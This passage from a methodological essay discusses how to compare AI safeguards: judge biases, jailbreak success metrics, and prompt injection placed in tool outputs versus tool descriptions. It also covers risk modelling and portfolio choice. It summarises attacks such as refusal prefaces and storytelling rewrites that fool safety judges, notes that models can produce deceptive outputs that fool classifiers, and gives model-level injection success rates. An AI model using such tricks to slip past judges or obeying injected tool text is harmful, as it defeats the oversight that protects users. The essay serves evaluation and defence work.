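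The condition is sufficient but not necessary, because a difference in bias can exaggerate a true gap without reversing it. Xu and colleagues stress that they assume equal error rates in their model and don't establish them experimentally. They also warn that an attacker who knows the judge could look for harmful outputs it misses.

### Safeguards that change the judge's errors

Many safeguards change how a system writes as well as what it reveals. For example, refusal training may add apologies and warnings. If these affect the judge's verdicts, the safeguard changes both the true rate and the judge's error rates.

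In *Style Over Substance*, Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026) added fixed pieces of text before or after 300 harmful replies and 300 refusals, leaving the replies themselves unchanged, and gave both versions to eight automatic judges. When a short refusal preceded a harmful reply, GPT-4o-mini changed 19.9% of its correct "unsafe" verdicts to "safe". When it judged identical text repeatedly, it changed its verdict on only 0.5% of replies. Including the few verdicts that changed from "safe" to "unsafe", the share of harmful replies it labelled "unsafe" fell from 97% to about 78%. A safeguard that only put such a refusal before every harmful answer would therefore appear to cut the attack success rate by about a fifth.

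Two other judges were far more robust. The same text changed 0.4% of Claude Haiku 4.5's correct verdicts, and no added text changed more than 1.2% for gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, a model built for moderation. But a different preface changed 12.3% of the correct verdicts of Llama Guard 4, another moderation model. When Zhou and colleagues told GPT-4o-mini to ignore tone and framing and grade only harmful content that someone could act on, the share of its correct verdicts that changed fell from 19.9% to 1.7%.

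*Know Thy Judge* (2025) found similar effects from rewriting whole outputs. When harmful outputs were rewritten in a storytelling style, the share that three judges missed rose by 12, 20 and 24 percentage points, while human judgements hardly changed. Rewriting outputs as bullet points slightly improved the accuracy of every judge tested. A safeguard that led the model to write more stories would therefore look better than it is, and one that led it to write more lists might look worse than its rival.

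False alarms can make a good safeguard look worse than it is. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) describes earlier evidence that models can produce deceptive outputs that sound harmful and fool safety classifiers. If a safeguard made a model give useless answers of this kind, a judge that relied on tone would count them as successful attacks.

Some judges also differ in what they count as success. Nguyen and colleagues tested one jailbreak that ranked first of eight, with a success rate of 96.0%, under a judge that checks only that certain refusal phrases are absent. The same jailbreak ranked last, at 2.7%, under a language model that checks how specific and convincing the answer is. The researchers read 50 of one model's replies and found that 31 merely restated the request. The language model wasn't always the strictest judge, however. It gave another method a success rate of 37.3%, while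 a third judge, a trained classifier, gave that method 0%. As Nguyen and colleagues point out, disagreement alone doesn't show which judge is wrong.

The order of systems can also change with the judge. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a published test of two Anthropic models. A rule-based judge gave attack success rates of 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while a ChatGPT judge gave 64% and 36%.

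Generating many responses to each request makes false alarms more likely. If a judge wrongly marks 1% of harmless responses, and its errors are independent, it will mark at least one of 100 harmless responses 63% of the time. A system that never complied would have an attack success rate of 63%. When Nguyen and colleagues generated 100 responses to each of 50 unaltered requests, the rate was 100% under the judge that looks for refusal phrases and 50% under the language model judge. Evaluators therefore have to measure false positives for the whole procedure, including the selection of responses, not only for single outputs.

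### The same attack in a different place

An accurate judge can't correct for attacks the testers never tried. This matters especially for AI agents, which use tools such as email or a bank account to carry out tasks. An attacker can place instructions in material the agent reads, and different parts of that material provide different entry points.

Sakib, Haque and colleagues (2026), in *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks*, tested 13 models by placing the same hostile text either in a tool's output, where benchmarks usually put it, or in the description that tells the agent what the tool does. The tasks and the definition of success stayed the same. Gemini-3-Flash followed the hostile instructions in 8.8% of cases when they were in the tool's output and 74.6% when they were in its description. For GPT-4.1, the rates were 54.9% and 6.8%.

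The 13 models form 78 pairs, and 35 of them (44.9%) switched order between the two tests. The share ranged from 38.5% to 57.7% across four groups of tasks. If the two orders were unrelated, about half the pairs would switch, and the 95% interval for the overall share, 39.7% to 52.6%, includes 50%. For these models, knowing which of two resists attacks better in one test gives little indication of which does in the other.

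Sakib and colleagues also compared safeguards, on a much smaller set of three models and one group of tasks.

| Safeguard | Attack success through tool output | Attack success through tool description | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.1% | 51.1% | 64.6% |
| Repeating the user's request | 10.4% | 54.6% | 72.9% |
| Marking off untrusted text | 17.4% | 53.9% | 68.8% |
| Filtering the available tools | 0.0% | 0.0% | 27.1% |

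Repeating the user's request is clearly helpful in the usual test, but not when the attack comes through the tool description. The increases of 3.5 and 2.8 points in the second column may be due to chance, so they don't show that the first two safeguards do harm. Even so, the usual test would have been a poor predictor of protection against the tool-description attack.

The filter dominates the other safeguards because it has the lowest rate in both columns. It therefore prevents the most attacks whatever mix of the two places an attacker uses, though far fewer tasks are completed with it. When neither of two safeguards has the lower rate in both columns, the evaluator has to decide how much weight to give each column. An attacker who can choose the place will pick the one where the safeguard works less well, so the higher of the two rates matters. By that measure, repeating the request and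 marking off text are no better than having no safeguard.

The same measure orders 15 of the 78 pairs of models differently from the usual test. For the median model, though, the usual test understated the higher rate by only 1.4 percentage points. A few large errors move some models past many others, so an order can be wrong even when most of the values behind it are nearly right.

Evaluators with little time can use earlier results to decide where to test first. In 76.9% of cases, the place where a model was more vulnerable in three groups of tasks was also where it was more vulnerable in the fourth. This figure is uncertain because it is based on only 13 models, and its interval is 59.6% to 92.3%.

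### From attack success to harm

Even a perfectly measured attack success rate is a surrogate endpoint, a stand-in for harm, like the arrhythmias in the drug trials described earlier. A treatment can improve a surrogate and still worsen the outcome if it also affects the outcome in other ways.

Suppose one heart drug prevents six deaths per 1,000 patients by reducing arrhythmias but causes nine through side effects, while a second prevents four and causes one. Ranking the drugs by the marker, arrhythmias, puts the first ahead, but overall it causes three more deaths per 1,000 patients than no treatment, while the second prevents three. As with a judge's bias, the order would be certain to be right only if the drugs differed more in their effects through the marker than in their effects by other routes.

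Before using a marker to rank treatments, researchers therefore need trials of several treatments showing that those that improved the marker more also improved the outcome more. It is not enough to show that patients with better markers live longer. The trial evidence applies best to new treatments that work similarly to the ones tested, since a drug with a different mechanism may have different side effects.

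Developers of AI safety tests seldom have such evidence. In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks. They describe a chain of stand-ins, in which test requests represent a kind of harm and a score then represents the system's answers. Only 79 benchmarks explicitly based their definitions or stand-ins on an established framework, external regulation or social standard. They also note that halving a toxicity score doesn't necessarily halve users' exposure to harm.

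Whether a test puts safeguards in the right order depends partly on which requests it uses. Chouldechova and colleagues examined ten requests that another study had used to test compliance with OpenAI's rules on political activities. They found that answering only one would clearly break the rules, while seven were borderline and two were clearly allowed. On such a test, a safeguard that correctly allows answers to harmless questions looks worse than one that refuses every request.

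The mix of requests matters even if each one is truly harmful. Yu and colleagues suggest multiplying the share of requests that a model fails to refuse by how often people make such requests. In their data for Claude 3 Haiku, the model failed to refuse 19.4% of test requests about violence and extremism and 15.2% of those about sexual content. But such requests made up 0.79% and 5.93% of real use. The products are about 15 unrefused requests per 10,000 for violence and 90 for sexual content, which reverses the order. (The published table gives 115 and 12, which don't match its own figures.)

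The same weighting can reverse the order of safeguards. If one safeguard cut the first failure rate by ten percentage points and another cut the second by five, the first safeguard would look twice as good in a test with equal numbers of both kinds of request. In real use, it would prevent about eight failures to refuse per 10,000 requests, while the second would prevent about 30. This still counts every request as equally harmful, so a company that cares more about violence would also need to weight the results by severity.

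For common harms such as fraud, a developer can check the whole chain by randomly assigning each safeguard to half of its customer accounts and comparing confirmed frauds over several months. For an engineered epidemic, there is no outcome to count, so the closest substitute is to measure a later link in the chain, such as whether novices with access to the system do better at a harmless laboratory task.

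### Checks an evaluator can run

Before the test, the evaluator writes down what counts as harm, where the requests come from and how many tries an attacker in the scenario would have, and applies the same rules to every safeguard. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) recommends choosing a series of limits on the number of tries in advance, so that nobody can pick a favourable one afterwards. It also recommends reporting both success per try and cumulative success, with confidence intervals, and stating what happens when an attack succeeds early. If the order of two safeguards changes as the number of tries grows, the evaluator uses the result for the number of tries the attacker would have in the scenario.

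The evaluator next checks the judge. People who don't know which safeguard produced each output should label a random sample from every safeguard, including outputs that the judge marked as harmless. The evaluator can then calculate the judge's TPR and FPR separately for each safeguard, as Chouldechova and colleagues advise for each system and attack method. Saving every response lets the evaluator run a second judge on the same outputs.

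These error rates will also be uncertain, but the order may still hold. Suppose the labels suggest a TPR between 0.80 and 0.95 and an FPR between 0.02 and 0.06 for both safeguards. Their actual values may differ within those ranges. If the observed rates are 12% and 30%, the formula for working backwards gives a true rate of at most 13% for the first safeguard and at least 27% for the second, so the first is better throughout these ranges. If the observed rates are 27% and 30.5%, the true rate could be as high as 32% for the first and as low as 28% for the second, so the test doesn't establish which is better.

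An evaluator can also test whether style affects the verdicts by adding a safeguard's typical opening or warning to harmful replies from the unprotected system and judging them again. If more verdicts change than when the judge sees identical text twice, the evaluator should correct the comparison or use a different judge. Finally, the evaluator can repeat the test with at least one other route of attack, and with requests weighted as in real use, to see whether the order of the safeguards depends on those choices. If it does, the evaluator should report the rates for each condition separately, so that whoever chooses the safeguard can use the rates that match their scenario.

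## How uncertainty in the risk model affects the order

Tests can measure what share of a risk each safeguard removes, but the size of the risk must be estimated with a model whose inputs may be wrong by a factor of a hundred or more. Whether these errors affect the choice of safeguard depends more on where they enter the calculation than on how large they are.

### When the unknown factor cancels

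Suppose a catastrophe has a baseline probability somewhere between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 100 a year. Safeguard A would multiply that probability by 0.3 and safeguard B would multiply it by 0.5. A would lower the probability by 0.7 in 100,000 at the bottom of the range and by 0.7 in 100 at the top, a thousand times as much. The developer therefore has little idea how much A would lower the probability. But A leaves less risk than B at every point in the range, so if the two cost the same, the developer should choose A.

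Let *U* be the uncertain factor, and let *a* and *b* be what remains of each unit of it under A and B. Then

remaining risk under A − remaining risk under B = *U* × (*a* − *b*)

Since *U* is positive, which safeguard is better depends only on the sign of *a* − *b*. The fixed yearly rate in the cumulative MOCET score cancels in the same way. An unknown amount that adds equally to both sides, such as the risk from attackers who never use the system, also cancels.

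This works only if *U* is the same under both safeguards and *a* and *b* don't depend on *U*. The second requirement could fail for the chat company, which is uncertain about the number of fraud attempts. There may be 10,000 a year or a million. Suppose a team of reviewers can stop every attempt up to a limit of 50,000 a year, while a filter stops 40% of attempts however many there are. With 10,000 attempts, the reviewers let none through and the filter lets through 6,000. With a million, the reviewers let through 950,000 and the filter 600,000. The reviewers are better below 125,000 attempts a year and the filter is better above that, so the company has to find out roughly how many attempts there are.

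The first requirement can fail without anyone noticing, because a risk model may leave out a link between two factors. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* acknowledges that its models don't connect the number of attackers with their chance of success, although more people would be expected to try an attack that works more often. Suppose safeguard A cuts the chance of success by 40% and safeguard B cuts the harm from each success by half. Without the link, A leaves 60% of the risk and B leaves 50%, so B is better. If the number of attackers falls in proportion to their chance of success, A leaves 0.6 × 0.6, or 36%, of the risk. A is then better if B doesn't deter anyone. The number of attackers no longer cancels out of the comparison because A changes it and B doesn't.

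Where cancelling does work, it allows useful statements about a risk that nobody can put in dollars. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) covers nine cyberattack scenarios and reports how many times larger the expected loss becomes when attackers have AI. It also divides the increase among the factors of each model. Because the factors multiply, their logarithms add, so each factor's contribution is the logarithm of the ratio by which it grew. If AI doubled the number of attackers, raised their chance of success by half, and changed nothing else, the number of attackers would account for log 2 / (log 2 + log 1.5), or 63% of the increase. This share would be the same whatever the baseline loss.

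But a larger ratio in one scenario than in another need not mean a larger increase in losses, because the baselines differ.

### When it does not cancel

Safeguards often act on different scenarios, each with its own unknown baseline. Suppose safeguard A removes 80% of the risk in scenario X, and safeguard B removes 50% of the risk in scenario Y. A is better if 0.8X is greater than 0.5Y, or if X is more than 0.625 times as harmful as Y. If the developer knew that X was the worse scenario, A would pass the dominance test for ranked harms. The comparison is harder when even the order of X and Y is uncertain.

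Suppose experts think the ratio X/Y could be anywhere from 0.1 to 10, and treat it as log-uniform. This means that equal multiplicative steps are equally likely, so the ratio is as likely to lie between 0.1 and 1 as between 1 and 10. A simulation that draws ratios at random from this distribution will find A better in 60% of draws, since

(log₁₀ 10 − log₁₀ 0.625) / 2 = 0.602

The ratio alone is not enough to justify choosing A. The expected reductions also depend on which of the two harms is uncertain, which cannot be determined from the ratio.

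| | X is 1, Y is uncertain | Y is 1, X is uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Share of draws in which A is better | 60% | 60% |
| Expected reduction from A | 0.80 | 1.72 |
| Expected reduction from B | 1.07 | 0.50 |

If X is known to be 1, Y ranges from 0.1 to 10 with a mean of 2.15. B's expected reduction is half that mean, or 1.07, while A always removes 0.80. B therefore has the larger expected reduction even though A removes more in most draws.

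The two measures disagree because the share of draws counts every win equally, whatever its size. A wins by 0.53 on average and at most 0.75, while B wins by 1.49 on average and at most 4.2. A developer who wants to minimise expected harm should choose B, because its wins are less frequent but much larger.

The expected values depend heavily on the top of the range. If the range for Y ended at 5 instead of 10, B's expected reduction would fall from 1.07 to 0.63, and A would be ahead on both measures. Experts usually know least about these extreme values. In the cyber models, nine human experts estimated the factors for one scenario, ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized firms. The resulting distribution for the total risk was so skewed that at least three quarters of the simulated values were below the mean. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* also warns that its estimates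 probably understate the total when a few extreme outcomes account for much of the harm, and recommends modelling those outcomes separately.

Differences in the width of the ranges can also change an order. For most of the cyber estimates, an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, stood in for the human experts, answering as five different specialists. In two scenarios, espionage by the most capable attackers and ransomware attacks on large firms, the results implied that access to current AI would *lower* the expected loss. One reason was the simulated experts' view that AI tools might mislead or slow down attackers. Another was that their ranges were often much narrower and more symmetric than the baseline's.

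Narrowing a factor's range can lower its mean even when its median rises. For example, a factor that is log-uniform from 0.1 to 10 has a median of 1 and a mean of 2.15. If an expert thinks AI would increase this factor a little, and is also more confident about its value, the new range might be 0.8 to 2. The median rises to 1.26, but the mean falls to 1.31. A comparison of expected values would then show a 39% fall in risk, although the expert thought AI would make the typical case worse. Before trusting such a result, an analyst should check whether the medians give the same order and, if they don't, whether the expert had a reason for ruling out the high values.

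The human and simulated experts also disagreed about how much AI would increase risk. In the ransomware scenario that both groups assessed, the increase the humans expected was in places more than ten times as large as the one the simulated experts expected. An error in size shared by all the estimates would not change their order, but the two groups also differed on the order. The humans' estimates of total risk rose steadily with the difficulty of the tasks an AI could complete. The simulated experts sometimes gave a lower risk for a more capable AI, although their instructions said that it could do everything the less capable one could. The humans may have been more consistent partly because they saw all the tasks at once.

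### Using the same draws for both safeguards

In each run, the simulations in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* draw a value for every parameter and calculate the risk from those values. All the values in a run come from one expert's estimates, because an expert who is pessimistic about one step may well be pessimistic about others. To compare two safeguards, the developer should also use the same draw to calculate the risk that remains with each safeguard, a technique known as paired simulation or common random numbers.

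If *R*_A and *R*_B are the remaining risks in a run, the variance of their difference is

Var(*R*_A − *R*_B) = Var(*R*_A) + Var(*R*_B) − 2 Cov(*R*_A, *R*_B)

The covariance measures how much the two risks rise and fall together. It is zero if the developer makes separate draws for each safeguard, and usually positive if both safeguards share the same draws, because a high baseline then raises both risks.

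In the first example, the remaining risks were 0.3*U* and 0.5*U*. With separate draws, the variance of the difference is (0.09 + 0.25) × Var(*U*), or 0.34 Var(*U*). With shared draws, it is 0.2² × Var(*U*), or 0.04 Var(*U*). Separate draws would therefore need 8.5 times as many runs to estimate the average difference with the same precision.

With enough runs, separate draws give the right average difference, but the share of runs in which each safeguard does better stays wrong however many runs there are. If the baseline is log-uniform between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 100, B seems better than A in 43% of runs with separate draws and in none with shared draws, because separate draws compare A in one possible world with B in another.

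Readers can make the same mistake with the results. Jackson and colleagues mention uncertainty intervals on expected annual damage as a typical output of these models. In this example, the remaining risk ranges from 0.3 to 300 in 100,000 under A, and from 0.5 to 500 in 100,000 under B. Because the ranges overlap almost completely, a reader might conclude that the model can't be used to distinguish the safeguards. To avoid this, the developer can report the range of the difference between the two risks, or of their ratio. Here the ratio of A's risk to B's is exactly 0.6.

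Safeguards should share a draw only for the factors they have in common. Their effectiveness, for instance, may be uncertain for unrelated reasons, in which case it should be drawn separately for each. If A leaves between 20% and 40% of the risk and B leaves between 35% and 65%, with every value in each range equally likely and each draw independent of the other, B leaves less risk than A in about 2% of draws, whatever the baseline.

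The comparison can also show which uncertainties are worth reducing. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* measured how much the distribution of total risk changes when one factor is known, and found that all four main factors contribute about equally to the uncertainty. To choose between safeguards, the developer would need to repeat this analysis for the *difference* in their remaining risk. If both safeguards act only on the chance of success, better estimates of the number of attackers would improve the estimate of total risk but would not change the choice.

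### Why the order settles before the values

Every simulation or test has a limited number of runs, so chance affects its results. Engineers comparing simulated designs noticed in the early 1990s that finding the better design takes far fewer runs than measuring how good it is. They called the approach based on this *ordinal optimisation*. Chen, He and Fu explain that it relies on comparing options "while the value of an estimate is still very poor".

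Suppose the true difference between two safeguards is one fifth of the standard deviation of that difference from run to run, and the errors are normally distributed.

| Runs | Standard error, as a share of the true difference | Chance of the wrong order |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 100% | 16% |
| 100 | 50% | 2.3% |
| 400 | 25% | 0.003% |

After 100 runs, the developer still has only a very rough estimate of the difference, but would pick the wrong safeguard only about once in 44 times. Quadrupling the runs halves the standard error, while the chance of a wrong order falls much faster. *Ordinal Optimization* (2013), in the Encyclopedia of Operations Research and Management Science, describes the order as converging exponentially.

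The closer two options' mean scores are, the more runs it takes to rank them. Shin, Broadie and Zeevi, in *Tractable Sampling Strategies for Ordinal Optimization*, relate the number of samples to 1/δ², where δ is the difference between the two means. If the difference is a tenth as large, the developer needs about a hundred times as many runs. Their analysis assumes separate samples for each option, and pairing the samples can reduce the number considerably. Very close options may not be worth separating, because choosing the slightly worse one does little harm.

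Ordinal optimisation supports the use of rough scores when their errors are random, but not when they are systematic. Suppose A is the better safeguard, but the risk model is biased towards B by one and a half times the true difference, perhaps because it overlooks a way around B. The estimates then centre on a difference half as large as the true one, in B's favour. More runs would make the developer more confident in B, while the chance of ranking A first would fall from 31% with 25 runs to 16% with 100 and 2.3% with 400.

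Running a simulation more times also adds no information about the world. If it is based on nine experts' estimates, a million runs will show what those estimates imply more precisely than a thousand, but the result will still depend on those experts' judgement.

### How often each option ranks first

Analysts sometimes summarise an uncertain comparison by the share of draws in which each option comes first. The draws can vary the weights given to different criteria as well as the inputs to a risk model. *SAGE* (Eslamimehr, 2026), which proposes a system of safety controls for AI, does this to compare ten models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The same calculation would apply to safeguards.

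Each model received the same 84 requests. The score gave 45% of its weight to avoiding harmful answers, 25% to being useful on harmless requests, 15% to steering harmful requests towards safe alternatives, and 15% to not refusing harmless requests. Eslamimehr then replaced these weights with 100,000 random sets. Claude Haiku 4.5 came first in 60.14% of the sets and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 39.86%.

These precise percentages depend on two very small gaps between Haiku and Sonnet. Both models had perfect scores for avoiding harmful answers and for not refusing harmless requests. For usefulness, Haiku scored 1.000 and Sonnet 0.975. For steering towards safe alternatives, Haiku scored 0.983 and Sonnet 1.000. Haiku therefore comes first whenever the weight on steering is less than about 1.5 times the weight on usefulness, which happens in about 60% of random sets of weights. When Eslamimehr required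 a weight of at least 40% on avoiding harmful answers, the shares hardly changed, because the two models are tied on that criterion.

If Sonnet had also scored 1.000 for usefulness, an increase of 0.025, it would have dominated Haiku and come first in every draw instead of 40% of them. Changes of this size are well within the study's uncertainty. The 95% interval for the overall score was 0.9925 to 1.0000 for Haiku and 0.9813 to 1.0000 for Sonnet. An AI judge assessed the answer in only 449 of 1,588 attempts, which left 30 assessed answers for Haiku and 37 for Sonnet. Eslamimehr notes that varying the weights can't make up for the missing judgements.

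An option's share of first places is also a poor guide to how good it is compared with the others. Gemini 3 Flash never came first, because Sonnet was at least as good on every criterion, yet with the original weights Gemini scored 0.9911, close to Sonnet's 0.9938. The other five models that could be scored never came first either. Haiku or Sonnet dominated each of them, so no random draws were needed to show this.

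Adding a similar option can change which safeguard comes first most often. Suppose safeguard A is best in 60% of draws and B in 40%. If the developer adds a modified version of A that does slightly better in half of the draws where A was best, and slightly worse in all the others, each version of A will come first in 30% of draws. B will then come first most often, although neither B nor the original A has changed. Reporting how far each option falls short of the best one, on average and in bad cases, avoids this problem and shows whether the differences are large enough to matter.

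### The optimizer's curse

A developer who chooses the safeguard with the best estimate should expect it to perform worse than estimated. Smith and Winkler (2006) showed in *The Optimizer's Curse* that this happens even if every estimate is right on average, because an option is more likely to rank first when its estimate happens to be too favourable.

In the simplest case, three options have the same true value, and each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates exceeds the true value by 0.85 on average. If the estimates for three equally good safeguards each had a standard error of ten percentage points, the one with the highest estimate would seem, on average, to remove 8.5 percentage points more of the risk than it does.

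The exaggeration shrinks as the true values move apart, because luck then has less influence on which option wins. It shrinks more slowly than the original paper reported, and Smith and Winkler published new figures in a correction (2007).

| Gap between neighbouring true values | Average exaggeration | Chance of choosing the best option |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 1 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 2 | 0.21 | 92% |
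| 3 | 0.07 | 98% |

At a gap of 1, the paper had given an exaggeration of 0.22, less than half the correct figure.

A safeguard can be overestimated and still be the best choice. *Valuing Winners* (Berman, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) separates errors in the estimate from errors in the choice. Suppose safeguards A and B remove 50% and 45% of a risk, but a test gives 48% for A and 55% for B. The developer chooses B, whose estimate is 10 points above its true value. That estimate is also 5 points above the true value of A, the better safeguard. The difference between these two errors, 5 points, is the loss from choosing B instead of A. Berman and colleagues call this loss regret, and it depends only on which option the developer picks.

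In their simulations of experiments with two options, the uncorrected estimates gave the lowest regret whenever the options truly differed. For estimating the winner's value, it was better to choose the winner with one part of the data and estimate its value with another when the options were similar, but the uncorrected estimate was better when they were far apart. Corrections can also make an estimate more variable, so a developer may be unable to tell whether a new safeguard is worth its cost. A developer can therefore often ignore the winner's curse if it only wants to pick the better of two equally well-tested safeguards, but not if it reports how much risk the winner removes.

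### When one estimate is noisier

The curse also affects the order when some estimates are noisier than others. Suppose we estimate from tests that safeguard A removes 60% of a risk, with a standard error of 20 percentage points, and that safeguard B removes 50%, with a standard error of 5. We would get roughly these standard errors by testing A against six attacks and B against 100. A has the higher estimate, but luck could account for much more of it than of B's.

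Smith and Winkler recommend adjusting the estimates with Bayesian methods, which they call "disciplined skepticism". The developer first states what it would expect of such a safeguard before seeing the test. This expectation, the *prior*, has a mean *μ* and a standard deviation *τ*. The developer then moves each estimate *y* towards the prior mean, and moves it further the larger its standard error *s*:

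*b* = *τ*² / (*τ*² + *s*²)

adjusted estimate = *μ* + *b* × (*y* − *μ*)

This adjustment is called *shrinkage*. If safeguards of this kind typically remove 30% of the risk, with a standard deviation of 10 points, then

A: *b* = 100 / (100 + 400) = 0.2, and the adjusted estimate is 30 + 0.2 × 30 = 36%

B: *b* = 100 / (100 + 25) = 0.8, and the adjusted estimate is 30 + 0.8 × 20 = 46%

B is now ahead by ten points. If the prior is right and the errors are normal and independent, there is about an 84% chance that B really is better. If the two standard errors had been equal, *b* would have been the same for A and B, and shrinkage would have brought the estimates closer together without changing their order.

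The reversal depends on the prior. If the prior's standard deviation were more than about 27 points, a result of 60% would be less surprising and A would stay ahead. A would also stay ahead if safeguards of this kind typically removed more than about 47% of the risk.

One remedy is to estimate the prior from the results of similar options. *SAGE* (2026), a paper on improving prompts that is unrelated to Eslamimehr's study of the same name, does this for rewritten prompts. The noise in its tests was larger than the estimated spread of true effects, so the paper shrank the apparent improvements substantially. A developer that has tested dozens of filters could do the same. A developer with only two or three earlier results would be safer trying several plausible priors and checking whether the order changes.

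Shrinkage also can't remove a bias that the standard error leaves out. If an automatic judge assessed B and might have shifted its result by 15 points in either direction, B's total uncertainty would be about 16 points instead of 5. Its adjusted estimate would then fall to 35.7%, slightly below A's 36%. Extra data don't necessarily help with this either. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) found that choosing a policy with a model trained on one sample and evaluating it with a model trained on another can still produce spurious gains, unless the models have the correct form and are trained without regularisation, which penalises extreme fits. The paper also surveyed published research and found that 21% of studies had set aside data to check a model's predictions but still used the original model to report how well the chosen policy would perform.

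When harms range over several orders of magnitude, uncertainty can push an estimate up or down. Suppose the expected loss in a threat model is $100 million a year from a novel kind of attack, give or take a factor of ten, and $20 million from a familiar kind, give or take a factor of two. Before seeing these estimates, experts would have expected about $1 million for either, give or take a factor of ten. If these margins are standard deviations on a logarithmic scale, shrinkage toward the experts' prior estimate lowers the central estimate to $10 million for the novel attack and $16 million for the familiar one, which reverses their order.

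But those are medians. The novel attack remains much more uncertain, and its small chance of an enormous loss raises its mean to about $38 million, compared with $19 million for the familiar attack. The novel attack therefore ranks first again by expected loss, even though the familiar attack has the larger typical loss. A developer has to decide whether the score should represent typical or expected loss before asking whether its order is right.

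## Choosing several safeguards when they overlap and attackers adapt

A developer choosing several safeguards should compare sets of them, because the best set often isn't made up of the highest-ranked individual safeguards. Two safeguards may stop the same attempts, so the value of each depends on what else is in place. It also depends on the attackers, who may change their method in response to a new safeguard.

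### The third-ranked safeguard in the best pair

Suppose the company with the chat assistant tests three safeguards against fraud. A stops 60% of attempts, B stops 55% and C stops 40%. If the company can afford two and works down the list, it buys A and B. But B stops almost the same attempts as A, so together they stop only 62%. C works in a different way and stops 40% of attempts whether or not A would have stopped them. Together, A and C stop

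1 − (1 − 0.6) × (1 − 0.4) = 76%

With A in place, B adds 2 percentage points and C adds 16, so the best pair includes C, even though C ranks last on its own. The company could therefore choose the wrong pair even if it measured each safeguard perfectly by itself.

This is an example of the conflict Cox found between funding measures from the top of a priority list and maximising their total benefit. He thinks risk reductions are often uncertain and correlated in practice, and says scoring systems ignore these correlations in areas such as homeland security, environmental risk and software vulnerabilities.

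Correlation can matter even when safeguards don't overlap. Suppose there is a 60% chance that attackers write in English and a 40% chance that they write in other languages. Safeguards D and E work only against attacks in English, and would prevent losses of $10 million and $9 million in two separate scenarios. Safeguard F works only against attacks in other languages, and would prevent $10 million in a third scenario. The expected reductions are $6 million, $5.4 million and $4 million. D and E have the highest expected total of any pair, $11.4 million, but a 40% chance of preventing nothing, while D and F are certain to prevent $10 million. A company that cares only about the expected total can follow the list, because expected values add up even when the outcomes are correlated. A company that would go bankrupt after one bad year may prefer D and F. Cox recommends portfolio optimisation,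 which takes such preferences into account.

The company could instead re-rank the remaining safeguards after each purchase by how much they would add. This method selects A and C in the first example, but it can miss the best set. Suppose one safeguard stops 60% of attempts and overlaps equally with two others, which stop 50% each and have no attempts in common. The company would buy the first, and adding either of the others would raise the total to 80%. The other two together would have stopped every attempt. Safeguards can also depend on each other. Closing fraudsters' accounts achieves little without identity checks to stop them from opening new ones, and those checks achieve little if the company never closes an account. Comparing whole sets is safer, and it is feasible for short lists, since ten candidates form only 1,024 sets.

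### Costs and a budget

Suppose A costs $60,000 a year, B costs $20,000 and C costs $40,000, and C is independent of both A and B. The best set of safeguards then depends on the budget.

| Budget | Best set | Attempts stopped |
|---|---|---|
| $20,000 | B | 55% |
| $60,000 | B and C | 73% |
| $100,000 | A and C | 76% |
| $120,000 | A, B and C | 77% |

With $60,000, a company that starts at the top of the list buys A and stops 60% of attempts, while the best set for that budget stops 73%. The best set includes B at $60,000 and $120,000 but not at $100,000, so no fixed priority list could give the best set for every budget.

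A common rule of thumb is to buy the safeguard with the largest reduction per dollar first. B stops 27.5% of attempts per $10,000, while A and C each stop 10%. Once the company has B, C adds 4.5 percentage points per $10,000 and A adds only 1.2. A company following the rule therefore buys B and then C, which is the best set for $60,000. With $100,000, it would buy the same two and have too little left for A, so it would miss the better pair.

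All these comparisons need cardinal reductions. The safeguards would still rank A, B, C if they stopped 60%, 20% and 10% of attempts, but B and C together would then stop only 28%, and the company should spend its $60,000 on A. Reduction per dollar also requires a true zero. A score of 12 for $20,000 is better value than a score of 5 for $10,000, but if the zero is arbitrary, we can add 10 to both scores, which makes the second better value. The number of fraud attempts can still be unknown, because it cancels out of the comparisons.

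### Safeguards that belong in every good set

A developer that can't identify one best set of safeguards may still be able to decide on some of the safeguards in it. *Preference Programming for Robust Portfolio Modeling and Project Selection* (Liesiö, Mild and Salo, 2007) presents a method for choosing which projects to fund when information about their value is incomplete. The developer lists every affordable set, discards each one that another set dominates, and checks what the remaining sets have in common. *RPM* (Mild, Liesiö and Salo, 2005) summarises the result in a "core index" for each project, the share of the remaining sets that contain it. A project with an index of 1 is in all of them and deserves funding, and one with an index of 0 can be rejected.

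Suppose the chat company knows that fraudulent messages do more harm than false invoices, but not how much more. It can afford two of four safeguards, which cost the same and don't overlap. Refusal training removes 40% of the harm from messages and 30% from invoices. Request limits remove 30% and 10%, an invoice detector removes 10% and 50%, and warnings to users remove 10% and 10%. The table gives the running totals needed for the dominance test for ranked harms.

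| Pair | Share removed, messages | Messages and invoices, added |
|---|---|---|
| Training and limits | 0.7 | 1.1 |
| Training and detector | 0.5 | 1.3 |
| Training and warnings | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Limits and detector | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| Limits and warnings | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Detector and warnings | 0.2 | 0.8 |

Training with the detector dominates the last four pairs, but neither of the first two pairs dominates the other. Both of those pairs include training, so the company can fund it immediately and reject the warnings, which are in neither. The limits are better than the detector only if messages do more than twice as much harm as invoices, so the company can ask its experts about that ratio.

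*Incomplete Cost and Budget Information in Robust Portfolio Modeling* (Liesiö, Mild and Salo, 2006) also works out the budgets at which a project should certainly be selected. In the company's case, training belongs in the best set at any budget that pays for at least one safeguard, and the warnings belong in it only when the company can afford all four. For safeguards that overlap, the company would need the extension in *Robust Portfolio Modeling with Incomplete Cost Information and Project Interdependencies* (2008).

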